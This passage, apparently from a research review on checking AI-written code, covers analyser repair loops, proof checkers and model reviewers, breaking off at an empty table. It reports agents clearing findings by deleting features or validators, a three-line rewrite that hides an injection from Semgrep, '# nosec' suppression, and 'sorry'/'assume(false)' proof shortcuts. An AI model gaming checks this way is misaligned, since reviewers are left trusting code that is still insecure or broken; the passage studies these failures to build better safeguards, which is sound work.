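| Method | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy | Tokens on RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 31.4% | 38.9% | 52.5% | 1.0 |
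| Self-Refine (no analyser) | 31.2% | 37.7% | 63.5% | 18.3 |
| FDSP | 31.2% | 2.4% | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 30.2% | 24.6% | 61.6% | 8.5 |
| PromSec | 29.3% | 38.1% | 44.7% | 24.1 |
| Comment | 34.3% | 38.9% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 34.8% | 28.6% | 64.4% | 1.7 |

No method beat the single attempt on all three benchmarks. The only statistically significant gains were on RiskyPy, where FDSP gained 13.7 points, Steering 11.9, and Self-Refine, which used no analyser, 11.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from making DeepSeek re-examine its program. Similarly, the agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment found some of their faults after receiving a message that verification had failed. Semgrep mainly made the process more efficient. Because it gave the model a line and a reason, Steering used less than a tenth of Self-Refine's tokens. The reduction in time was smaller because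 Steering scanned after every line. On RiskyPy it took 9.6 times as long as a single attempt, compared with 18 times for Self-Refine.

Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs that the judge considered safe from 54.3% to 77.6%, but it also lowered the share that worked from 96.3% to 82.2%.

For the Qwen models, the losses were as large as the gains or larger, and no method significantly improved either model on any of the benchmarks. The difference between DeepSeek and Qwen is clearest for the rule against `eval`, the Python function that runs text as code. Removing `eval` usually means redesigning the code around it. Under Steering, DeepSeek turned 21 of 33 such cases from insecure into working, secure programs and broke none. The larger Qwen model did this in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23. It did better with a rule that requires a safer XML parser (a component that reads a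 common data format), where the repair is to swap one library for another, but it still repaired only 9 of 99 cases and broke 6.

DeepSeek is newer than the Qwen models and comes from another company, so the comparison cannot show which of its advantages mattered. All three models also wrote single files without the tools of a coding agent. An agent that runs its own program after each repair would detect some of these breakages.

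### A server that nobody could reach

BaxBench runs each application in a container, an isolated environment with its own network address. The task description requires the server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, so that it accepts connections from outside. A Semgrep rule flags this setting because a programmer may expose a server to the internet by accident. The usual fix is to listen on a loopback address, which accepts connections only from the same machine, but this makes the application unreachable in BaxBench.

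Under Steering, this alert came up in 83 cases where the original program had worked. In 79 of them, the models obeyed the false alarm and removed the required setting, which broke the program, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. Lunghi and colleagues call this *overcompliance* and contrast it with human developers, who tend to ignore an analyser that raises too many false alarms.

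An unreachable server also looks safer if an evaluation counts only successful attacks. Exploits succeeded against 32.1% of DeepSeek's original applications, 22.2% of those it wrote under Steering, and none under FDSP. That measure would rank FDSP first, but no exploit succeeded there because only 2.4% of the applications still worked.

How the alert was presented to the model seems to have mattered. With Comment, which passes on Semgrep's message without a recommended remedy, 35.3% of DeepSeek's applications still had a Semgrep alert at the end. That is about as many as without any guidance, though slightly more of the applications worked. The recommendations GPT-5.2 wrote may therefore explain part of the 79 of 83. DeepSeek also did not act on every alert under Steering. One rule flags programs that fetch web addresses supplied by a user, which many RiskyPy tasks ask for, and DeepSeek kept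 the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases. So a model can ignore an alert that contradicts its task, but a general instruction to do so did not make DeepSeek do it reliably.

### Fewer alerts without more security

On RiskyPy, four methods (two versions of FDSP, Comment, and Steering) were each compared with a single attempt on three models, for 12 comparisons in all. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12. The share that worked and were secure, according to the separate judge, rose significantly in two.

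The share of working, secure programs fell in seven of the other ten comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose by half a point in another, so most of these were not gains that the sample was too small to detect. Only the 9.1-point rise for FDSP with Semgrep on DeepSeek looks like an improvement that a larger sample might confirm. For the larger Qwen model under Steering, the share of working programs without alerts rose by 25 points, while the share of working, secure programs fell by four.

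An alert-free program from a repair loop is therefore weaker evidence than one the model wrote without seeing any alerts. Without the loop, the absence of alerts depends only on the code and the rules. The loop prompts the model repeatedly until the analyser reports no alerts, so it will also accept programs that pass for reasons other than a correct repair, such as a missing feature or a construction that the rule doesn't cover.

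*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve AI-generated code. Kadam used Claude Opus 5.5 to select the studies and extract their results, then checked its decisions. According to one of these studies, by Tessa and colleagues, analysers overstated the security of generated code by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37–60% of the programs counted as secure did not work. If the factor is the share of programs that look secure divided by the share that are, it can reach 21 only when fewer than 5% are secure, because an analyser can pass at most 100%. It would then describe conditions in which nearly every program was insecure, and would be unsuitable for correcting other figures. Three of that study's five authors also worked on the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues.

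Kadam also ran a large experiment that gave every method the same number of calls to the model. His repair loop gave the model up to three alerts per round and kept a revision only if it had fewer alerts and passed the examples in the task description. The main comparison was with *best-of-four*, in which the model writes four programs independently and a script discards those that fail the examples, then picks the one with the lowest weighted count of alerts. Best-of-four uses the same analysers, but the model never sees their alerts.

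The first three columns of figures show how many programs for the PythonSecurityEval benchmark still had a security alert. The last three show how many programs for the CWEval benchmark passed both its functional and security tests.

| Model | Alerts: one attempt | Alerts: best-of-four | Alerts: loop | Secure: one attempt | Secure: best-of-four | Secure: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7% | 31.2% | 13.8% | 74.9% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
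| gpt-oss-120b | 44.9% | 37.8% | 16.1% | 45.0% | 48.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.7% | 38.3% | 16.5% | 47.3% | 50.4% | 52.7% |

The loop left fewer than half as many programs with alerts as best-of-four did. On the security tests it was ahead by 0.9 to 5.0 points, which is within the margin of error for every model. On BaxBench it was behind on three of the four models, again within the margin. Both methods scored higher than a single attempt on both benchmarks, so the analysers probably helped. But showing their alerts to the author added little benefit that the tests could detect over using the analysers to help choose among four programs.

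As the number of samples grew from four to sixteen, the programs chosen by alerts from both Gemma models failed more of the hidden tests on HumanEval+, an older set of programming problems. With more candidates, the script is more likely to find a wrong program that has few alerts and passes the visible examples.

The loop also seemed to make the code correct less often. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 96.4% of the HumanEval+ problems in one attempt and 90.2% with the loop. The models showed no such drop on contest problems published after their training, so Kadam suspects that they had seen HumanEval+ before or had little room to improve on it.

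In a wider test on Gemma 4 31B, Kadam compared 29 published techniques for writing secure code with a similar best-of-four baseline. Twenty-three lowered the number of insecure patterns that a rule-based detector found, but only six raised the share of programs that both worked and passed the security tests. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, though the gap between 23 and six is hard to explain by chance alone.

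### Rules that the code does not reveal

Security rules apply to almost every program, so Semgrep and Bandit can ship with them. A project also has its own rules, which may forbid the code that stores data from depending on the code that displays web pages, or require a test for every new command. An analyser without these rules can't detect when code breaks them, just as an analyser without the shop's discount policy can't detect a wrong discount.

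*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) studied what agents do about violations of such rules. The study used 30 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) that added small features to ten open-source projects. Five were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects, mostly violations of project rules and a few ordinary bugs. Three Claude models then tried to repair each change five times. In one condition, they worked alone and were told to review the change and fix any problems. In the other, they were told to fix the findings of an outside checker, CodeAssure, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair but no code.

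CodeAssure is a commercial product, and Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes it. The same team wrote the program that scored the repairs, though separately from the checker. The team specified the defects and how to detect them before any agent ran. After reviewing some scored outcomes, it added rules for emptied files and reverted renames and rescored every run. Agents with the checker had different instructions and could take a second session if findings remained, so the comparison tests the whole workflow rather than the findings alone.

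Nine free tools, including Semgrep, SonarQube, Pylint and the Rust compiler with its linter, together found eight of the 31 defects. The Rust tools found six of the eight, partly because some projects had written their rules into the build settings, where breaking a rule stops the program from compiling. CodeAssure found all 31, but someone had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. Several of the free tools accept custom rules too, so the result is better evidence for writing down a project's rules than for choosing one analyser over another.

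The agents had no compiler, so Wynter built the programs afterwards and counted a run as repaired only if the code compiled and kept its feature. Each percentage below is out of 125 runs.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with checker, deletions not reported | Repaired with full checker | Feature deleted alone | Feature deleted, deletions not reported | Feature deleted with full checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
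| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 54% | 69% | 13 runs | 19 runs | 7 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 70% | 90% | 31 runs | 29 runs | 2 runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 85% | 93% | 44 runs | 17 runs | 0 runs |

The checker helped mostly with rules that an agent could not infer. The models working alone succeeded in 14 or 15 of 15 runs on defects visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. On project structure rules, they succeeded in 5 to 19 of 45 runs alone and in 35 to 45 with the checker (before the compile check). The hard part was noticing the problem, as it was with the defects that Patel and colleagues described to their agents.

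The right half of the table concerns an unwanted way of clearing a finding: deleting the new file that breaks a rule, which also removes the feature. Fable, the largest model, did this in more than a third of its runs when working alone. The defect was gone in 80% of these solo runs, compared with 72% for Sonnet, but Fable had repaired the defect and kept the feature in only 45%. CodeAssure has a check that reports deleted files as a new finding. With that check turned off, its other findings hardly reduced Sonnet's deletions and were associated with more deletions by Haiku. For Fable, the check affected the number of working repairs less than the number of deletions, because some of the code Fable wrote instead of deleting the file did not compile.

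Agents also exposed a gap in the deletion check, intentionally or not. In two Python changes, the planted defect was a validator (code that rejects bad input) that imported something from a forbidden part of the project. In 21 runs, the agent removed the import by deleting the validator but kept the file. The program no longer rejected bad input, and the check missed this because it only detected missing files.

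An incomplete report can also make an agent do worse than it would alone. One change added a required argument to a function but left four calls without it. CodeAssure reported only one of these calls, while Pylint, which is free, reported all four. In four of five runs with CodeAssure, Haiku fixed the reported call and stopped, and CodeAssure then reported nothing more, although three calls were still broken. Working alone, Haiku fixed all four in every run. The larger models gave the new argument a default value, which fixed all four calls at once.

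The checker's findings did protect correct code. On the five changes without a defect, agents told to review and fix the code still edited it in 64% of runs for Haiku, 80% for Fable and 100% for Sonnet. Fable deleted the feature in its remaining five runs. When agents were given the checker's findings instead, the list was empty and they changed nothing. The different instructions may explain much of this, since an agent told to fix an empty list of findings has nothing to do.

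### Fixed, deleted or silenced

An alert can disappear in ways that leave the fault in place or do other damage. The crudest way is to delete the feature. Breaking the program's syntax also works, because an analyser reports nothing about a file it cannot parse. Lunghi and colleagues had to discard unparseable repairs in FDSP because the loop would otherwise have accepted them as clean.

A rewrite can also take the code outside the rule. Since Semgrep by default loses track of text that passes through a Python set, three pointless lines would hide the injection in the online shop's function `amount_due`:

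```
names = set()
names.add(user)
user = names.pop()
```

The variable `user` holds the same text as before, so the attack still works. A model can produce code like this without intending to deceive anyone. If it keeps rewriting the code until the alert goes away, it may stop at a version in which the flaw remains but the analyser no longer detects it.

It is hard to say how often this happens. On RiskyPy, when Semgrep interrupted a model under Steering, 8.6–12.1% of cases ended with a working program that no longer triggered the rule but was still insecure. That is an upper limit, because the remaining weakness may have been unrelated to the alert. Kadam cites a user study of the repair tool CORE in which human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL. Another study in the same review found that adding a static-analysis check to a loop raised the rate of hidden security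 damage from 12.5% to 20.8%. The rules flagged dangerous code but not the removal of code that had protected the program.

The last way to silence an alert is to suppress it explicitly. Current analysers have their own versions of Lint's directives for this. In Bandit, for instance, the comment `# nosec` at the end of a line turns off alerts for that line. Such a comment looks worse than a rewrite because the scan still shows that somebody overruled the analyser, but that record also makes it easier to review than the three lines above.

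Suppressing an alert is right when the flagged behaviour is safe in the program or required by the task. For the 79 BaxBench servers, the correct response was to leave the setting alone and mark the alert as a false alarm. Forbidding suppression would have forced the models to break the program, but allowing it without conditions would let a model dismiss every inconvenient alert as a false alarm.

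The final scan is not enough to show what happened. A test that uses the feature and another that attempts the attack described in the alert can distinguish most of the cases.

| What the author did | Alert in the final scan | Test of the feature | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the fault | Gone | Passes | Fails |
| Deleted or disabled the feature | Gone | Fails | Fails |
| Rewrote the code so that the rule no longer matches | Gone | Passes | Succeeds |
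| Suppressed a false alarm | Suppressed | Passes | Fails |
| Suppressed a true alert | Suppressed | Passes | Succeeds |

The first three rows look the same in the scan results. The attack test alone doesn't show whether code was repaired or deleted, which is why FDSP looked perfect on BaxBench. The two tests can also miss problems. An attack test covers only the attacks its writer thought of, and a violation of a project's structure may have no attack to try, so a person has to compare the new code with the rule.

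A useful record would therefore keep the original alert, the code before and after, and the results of both tests. It would also name the analyser's version and list the rules that were switched on, because a missing rule produces the same silence as a repaired fault. If the author kept the flagged code, the record should quote the part of the specification that requires it. For the BaxBench server, an entry might read:

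```
alert      server accepts connections from any address
place      server.py, line 41
decision   keep
reason     the task requires the server to listen on 0.0.0.0
feature    a client outside the container connects: passed
attack     prepared exploits: none succeeded
accepted   by a reviewer other than the author model
```

The quotation matters because an author that has misread the task will give its misreading as the reason. A reviewer can check exact words against the original, but not a paraphrase.

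Lunghi and colleagues propose something similar but did not test it. In their loop, the model must either fix the code behind each alert or justify the flagged behaviour against the specification. Their results give some reason to doubt that this would work, since the models removed the network setting even though they already had permission to keep it. Having to write down a reason might make a difference, though. For now, the researchers recommend withholding from the model any alerts that contradict the task. Someone has to identify those alerts using the specification, which the analyser doesn't have.

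## Proof checkers, and who writes the specification

A *proof checker* verifies code against a specification, which a fixed analyser usually lacks. The author supplies the code, a specification in formal logic, and a proof that the code satisfies the specification on every permitted input. The checker, a small fixed program, accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of the logic.

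Users don't have to trust a proof's author, because who wrote the proof doesn't affect whether its steps are valid. The checker should reject a faulty proof whether it came from a guess, a misunderstanding of the code or an attempt to cheat. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one may take many failed attempts. The method also avoids the limits of Rice's theorem, because the checker only decides whether the given proof is valid. It rejects even a correct program if the proof is missing.

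### Sorting a list by throwing it away

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts whole numbers, and the specification requires only that the output is in order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. In Lean, a programming language with a proof checker, the model could submit this (slightly simplified):

```
def sort (xs : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem sort_in_order (xs : List Int) : InOrder (sort xs) := InOrder.nil
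```

The first line is the code, which returns an empty list for any input `xs`. The second line is the claim that `sort xs` is in order for every list `xs`, followed by its proof, `InOrder.nil`, which is the rule that an empty list is in order. The checker replaces `sort xs` with its definition, `[]`, so the rule matches the claim and the checker accepts the proof. It is correct to accept it, because an empty list contains no number larger than the next.

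A second requirement, that the output is a rearrangement of the input, excludes this program. The output must then contain the same numbers, each as often as before. Neither requirement is enough alone:

| Program | Output for [3, 1, 2] | Provably in order | Provably a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | [] | Yes | No |
| Replaces every number with 0 | [0, 0, 0] | Yes | No |
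| Returns the input unchanged | [3, 1, 2] | No | Yes |
| Insertion sort | [1, 2, 3] | Yes | Yes |

*Insertion sort* sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and puts the number back in front of the first one that is at least as large. The proof uses *induction*, which covers lists of every length in two steps. First, an empty list stays empty, so it meets both requirements. Second, the author assumes that the function correctly sorts every list of some length, and considers a list with one more number. The rest of that list comes back complete and in order, so the author only has to prove that the insertion keeps the order and adds exactly that number. Once the checker has verified both steps, the result holds for all lists, including those too long to test.

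A user learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance. The program may be wrong, or it may be right and the author failed to find a proof. Establishing that the program is wrong requires a proof of the opposite, for example that it turns `[1]` into an empty list.

### Searching for a proof or checking one

Lean and the older system Rocq check a proof that the author supplies. Both include tools that help build the proof, but a small core program, the *kernel*, makes the final check. With Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for the language Rust, the author writes the specification next to the code, and an automatic solver searches for a proof that the code meets the specification. The author usually has to provide hints such as *loop invariants*, statements that remain true on every pass through a loop.

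Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. Each pass through the loop takes the last digit off `cur` and adds it to the end of `res`. For 123, the values are:

```
cur   res
123     0
 12     3
  1    32
  0   321
```

The invariant is that continuing from the current row leads to 321. It holds in the first row, each pass preserves it, and in the last row `cur` has no digits left, so `res` must be the answer. The Verus and Lean proofs of this function rely on essentially the same invariant. In Lean, the author also has to justify the steps around it, which took the model Claude Opus 5.5 about 150 additional lines.

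A solver saves the author work, but Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) write in *VERINA* that solvers handle only limited kinds of problem and that their proofs can be brittle and hard to debug. Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company sells verification with Lean, add that people can re-check a Verus result only in Verus, whereas anyone can re-check a Lean proof from the file. Lean therefore requires less trust when the author is a model.

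### What the user still has to trust

A valid proof protects the user only if several other things are right.

| What the user trusts | What could go wrong | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | It permits an empty list | Tests of the specification, human review |
| The kernel | A bug makes it accept an invalid proof | Several separately written checkers |
| Unproved assumptions | An assumption replaces the missing proof | A list of all assumptions behind the theorem |
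| The compiler | The machine code behaves differently from the source | A compiler with its own proof, such as CompCert for C |
| The outside world | A database or processor doesn't behave as described | Tests of the real system |

Proof languages have placeholders that let people work on unfinished proofs. Lean's is `sorry`. In Verus, an author can write `assume(false)`, which makes any claim provable because a contradiction implies everything. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had to block both placeholders and stop models from replacing a requirement with `true`. Serbanuta and colleagues let their agents change only the proof. They compared the rest of the file byte for byte with the original, and rejected any proof that used assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones.

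The kernel is small, but it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, when AI models had become very good at finding them. He had not seen an agent try to exploit one unless asked to. The usual defence is to run the proof through several separately written checkers, hoping they don't share a bug. This is a form of N-version programming, so shared mistakes remain possible, although a false proof gets through only if every checker accepts it. Breitner went further and created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

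These safeguards make it possible to certify work that is too long for people to read. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, which he had written with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, shows that two of them contain the whole claim. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after the communities had confirmed that the files compile, that the theorem is exactly the statement in Mathlib (Lean's library of mathematics), and that several independent checkers accept the proof. They ran these checkers on an exported copy that could not execute any malicious code hidden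 in the source. One checker took 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### A statement everyone had already agreed on

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence: apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the zeta function has real part ½. Mathematicians had agreed on this statement for more than a century. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well over a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. Their project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about primes, whose proof would probably have failed if the underlying definitions were wrong.

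A program's purpose has none of these advantages. The owner of the online shop may not have considered whether returned orders count towards the discount, and the policy may change next month. A specification of the purpose can also be nearly as long as the program. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 programming-contest problems with code, specifications and proofs. The median lengths are 26 lines for the specification, 33 for the code and 94 for the proof. A reviewer who trusts the checker can skip the proof, but reading the specification instead of the code saves only a few lines, and most programmers find formal logic harder to read.

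### From 4.9% to every theorem

Ye and colleagues released the VERINA benchmark in May 2025. It has 189 Lean tasks, each with a prose description, correct code, a specification and tests. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and an adequate specification for 52.3%. When given the correct code and specification, it proved that the code met the specification for only 4.9%.

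In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues followed with 12,504 formal specifications, for which models had to write both code and proof. They call this *vericoding*, in contrast to "vibe coding", which starts from a loose description. Models usually had five attempts and received the error messages between attempts. Together, nine models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%.

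VeriContest, from May 2026, showed the same gap between code and proof. GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust code for 97.5% of the problems in one attempt and an adequate specification for 57.2%, but it proved only 13.8% of the reference programs correct. Given only the description, it succeeded at all three tasks (specification, code and proof) on 6.8% of the problems. On a sample of 200 problems, ten rounds of repair using error messages raised its share of successful proofs to 48.5%.

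By October, models had solved the proof-writing task. Serbanuta and colleagues translated 1,007 VeriContest programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The agents could submit each proof up to 40 times, but no proof needed more than seven.

| Date | Tasks | What the model writes | Best result |
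|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | VERINA, Lean | Proof | 4.9% in one attempt |
| September 2025 | Vericoding, Lean | Code and proof | 27% for nine models together |
| May 2026 | VeriContest, Verus | Proof | 13.8% in one attempt |
| October 2026 | VeriContest, Lean | Proof | 100% with repeated attempts |

The last two rows differ in more than the model. The October agents had tools, could run Lean as often as they liked between submissions, and could consult other accepted proofs. The choice of Lean was probably not decisive. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it solved 49 within ten attempts. Opus 5.5 may have seen those proofs in training, since they had been public since May, but there were no Lean versions it could have seen. Small models also improved quickly. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku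 4.5 proved none at any setting, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

All these tasks are small, self-contained programs. Researchers have begun to use larger ones. *P³* (2026) presents Lean4Commit0, a benchmark that draws on real GitHub libraries, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) tests models on proofs inside an existing code repository.

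### 80 wrong specifications out of 161

If a model misreads a task, it can repeat the mistake in the specification it writes, as it can in its tests and assertions, and the proof checker will still accept a proof that the code meets that specification. So when VERINA's tasks require code, a specification and a proof, the model must prove its code against the reference specification.

But experts get specifications wrong too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small Lean problems with specifications written by people. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had agents based on three models work through it, and found 80 of the specifications arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all. Another 13 specifications were sound, but the prose descriptions of those problems could also be read differently.

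In 48 of the 80, the expert had made an error in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" where the specification needed "if ... then". For the shop, the intended requirement might be "if the customer has at least ten orders, the price is 10% lower." The faulty version is "the customer has at least ten orders, and the price is 10% lower." No program can satisfy this for a customer with three orders, so the checker would reject every correct program. In 21 cases, the expert had misinterpreted the description.

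Trying to prove the code correct revealed only about half of the flawed specifications. In most of the other cases, the agents wrote a program and proved that it satisfied the flawed specification, especially when the flaw weakened the requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 34 problems.

Estimates of how often models write bad specifications vary widely. GPT-5.5 failed on 43% of the VeriContest problems. Opus 4.6 did much better on CLEVER's simpler problems, where 147 of its 161 specifications were judged valid after one attempt. The agents made those judgements themselves, and Sosso and colleagues inspected them. Only 59 specifications were proved equivalent to the expert's, but many of the others failed because the expert's version was wrong.

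*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest score, with only 28% of the specifications by the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passing. To pass, a specification had to accept every correct test case, and Gemini had to prove in Rocq that it did. Gemini completed this proof for only 30% of the specifications written by human experts, so the low score reflects its proofs more than its specifications. The failures include the 22% of Gemini's specifications that were rejected before the proof stage because they were not valid Rocq.

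Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved vericoding tasks and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. When a Dafny specification was too weak, the models gave trivial solutions, similar to a sorting function that returns an empty list. The sample may overstate the problem because weak specifications are easier to satisfy, which makes them more likely to appear among solved tasks.

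None of these figures covers the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is from Serbanuta and colleagues, whose Opus 5.5 agents restated 239 Verus specifications for the Lean translation. Tests and reviews found no errors, but restating a formal specification is easier than writing one from prose.

### Testing a specification

One can test a specification on inputs with known answers, before there is any code to prove. It should accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. For a sort, the input `[2, 1, 2]` is useful:

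| Proposed output | Right answer? | "In order" | "Each number smaller than the next, and a rearrangement" | "In order, and a rearrangement" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 2] | Yes | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| [] | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 1, 2] | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 1, 2] | No | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The first specification is too weak, and the second is too strong because it forbids repeated numbers in the output even when the input has them.

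Xie and colleagues used this method on a large scale. They produced wrong outputs by asking a model for plausible but faulty programs, by altering correct programs automatically, and by changing correct outputs. The median problem had 2,610 wrong outputs. They then converted the specifications into programs that could check these outputs. This worked for 85% of the specifications, and people reviewed the rest. The tests found 60 specifications that were too weak, even though experts had already reviewed them. In one problem, a function must return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification accepted the positions −9 and −8.

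Some specifications cannot run as programs, for example because they refer to infinitely many values. For these, Yang and colleagues had a model try to prove that the specification accepts each test case. If the model proves that the specification accepts a wrong output, the specification is too weak. If it fails to prove that the specification accepts a correct output, either the specification or the model could be at fault.

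A stronger test is to write a second specification separately and prove that the two are equivalent. In the CLEVER audit, this comparison exposed most of the errors, including many that the proofs about code had missed. But two specifications that no program can satisfy also count as equivalent, so Sosso and colleagues suggest also proving that at least one program satisfies each of them.

All these methods need a source of truth outside the author model, whose test cases and second specification could repeat its first misreading.

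### Cost, missing specifications and models of the system

The traditional objection to formal verification, that it takes far more labour than programming, no longer holds for proofs of small programs. The main run by Serbanuta and colleagues cost $1,792 for all 1,325 theorems, and a second run, which tried a cheap model first and used Opus 5.5 only where that failed, cost about $643. Specifications still take a lot of labour. Yang and colleagues' experts needed several person-weeks to write and review 164 of them, all for short functions.

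Most existing software has no formal specification, and Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well their results apply to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch. One option is to specify only the most important properties. According to Lean's website, for example, Amazon's cloud division AWS used Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Other properties can be specified with little knowledge of the program's purpose. In the Lean translation of Rust, for instance, a calculation that overflows counts as a failure, so a proof that the function returns a result also rules out overflow. Such partial proofs are useful, but like an empty report from Astrée, they do not cover requirements that nobody wrote down.

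The last objection is that the proof may be about a mathematical model of the system, not the system itself. The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean* explains that formal verification requires people to first describe a system in mathematical terms, and that this description can be wrong. AWS's proofs are about a version of Cedar written in Lean, but customers use separate production code. AWS checks the production code against the Lean version by *differential testing*, which runs both on the same inputs and compares the results.

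Serbanuta and colleagues did the same with their translated programs. All 19,555 test cases gave the same output in Rust and in Lean. This is good evidence that the translation works, but the cases came from only 105 of the 1,007 programs. For most of the others, the claim that the Lean proof applies to the Rust code depends on the translator being correct.

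## A second model as the checker

A *model reviewer* is a language model that judges code, whether or not it also wrote the code. It can work from a task description in ordinary prose, which neither a fixed analyser nor a proof checker can use. Given the function `amount_due` and the shop's discount policy, it can report that line 6 gives the discount to the wrong customers, without anyone first writing an assertion or a theorem.

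### Wrong numbers that agree with each other

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, ran fixed checks and a model reviewer on the same small packages of scientific results. Each package contained a program, a log of its run, a file of results and a report. The fixed checks traced every number in the report back to its source. They flagged all 49 packages in which Dong had made the files inconsistent. In another 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results and the report, so the files were consistent and the fixed checks flagged none of them.

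The model reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, flagged 23 of the 25. It usually did so by working out the result from the program, for instance finding a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of 74 packages that were supposed to be clean. Eight of those alerts identified real, unintended defects in the test material, and the other four were false alarms.

A fixed validator and a model each found faults in data tables that the other missed. The validator flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The model found mixed units and swapped columns that no rule covered. It flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with one shuffled column, since finding those faults requires comparing many rows.

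An AI agent, Claude, designed and ran these studies under Dong's direction, and models made every judgement that the programs could not make. The counts of flagged packages don't depend on those judgements, but the verdict on the 12 supposedly clean packages does.

### Rules, repeatability and a guaranteed difference

A user can look up what a Ruff rule covers, but a model reviewer has no list of what it checks, and small changes to its instructions can alter what it flags. Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to look for behaviour that the visible tests did not cover. The reviewer then flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs, up from 10. Alerts on correct programs also seemed to rise, by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance.

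The checking model can also give a different verdict when it reads the same code again. Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python functions and collected 110 that passed the tests it had been shown but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6-terra flagged 10.7% of them on average in a single reading. Over eight separate readings, it flagged 30.0% at least once. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose, from about 4.5% to 16.0%.

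If every faulty program had the same 10.7% chance of being flagged at each reading, eight readings would have caught 1 − 0.893^8, or about 60%. They actually caught half that, because some faults are much harder for this reviewer to find than others, and rereading mostly finds the easier ones again. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts the same effect for programs written separately from one specification.

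Reviews vary similarly in how often they find planted defects. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026) reports two sets of 24 reviews that used identical prompts in their first round. One set found the planted defect 15 times and the other 20 times. The size of the gap is uncertain because Kwon did not confirm that the model version and settings stayed the same, and the reviews covered only eight different cases. Still, the gap is as large as many gains that people attribute to better review procedures.

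Unlike a fixed analyser, the reviewer is also not guaranteed to differ from the author, because it reads the same description and may have learned from much the same data. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such a reviewer will tend to accept the author's plausible errors, and that without a fixed standard of truth its verdicts are unreliable whether it accepts or rejects the code. These claims are hypotheses, and the paper found no earlier experiment that measured shared failures between a model that writes code and a model that only reviews it.

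### Claude and Codex review each other

Developers often let one coding agent write a change and another review it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang and colleagues tested every author-reviewer pairing of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5. They used 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, all published after the models' training data ended. The reviewer received the problem and the author's draft but could not run anything. It had to return either the draft or a corrected version as a complete program, which the researchers ran against hidden tests.

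| Author | Reviewer | Passed | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
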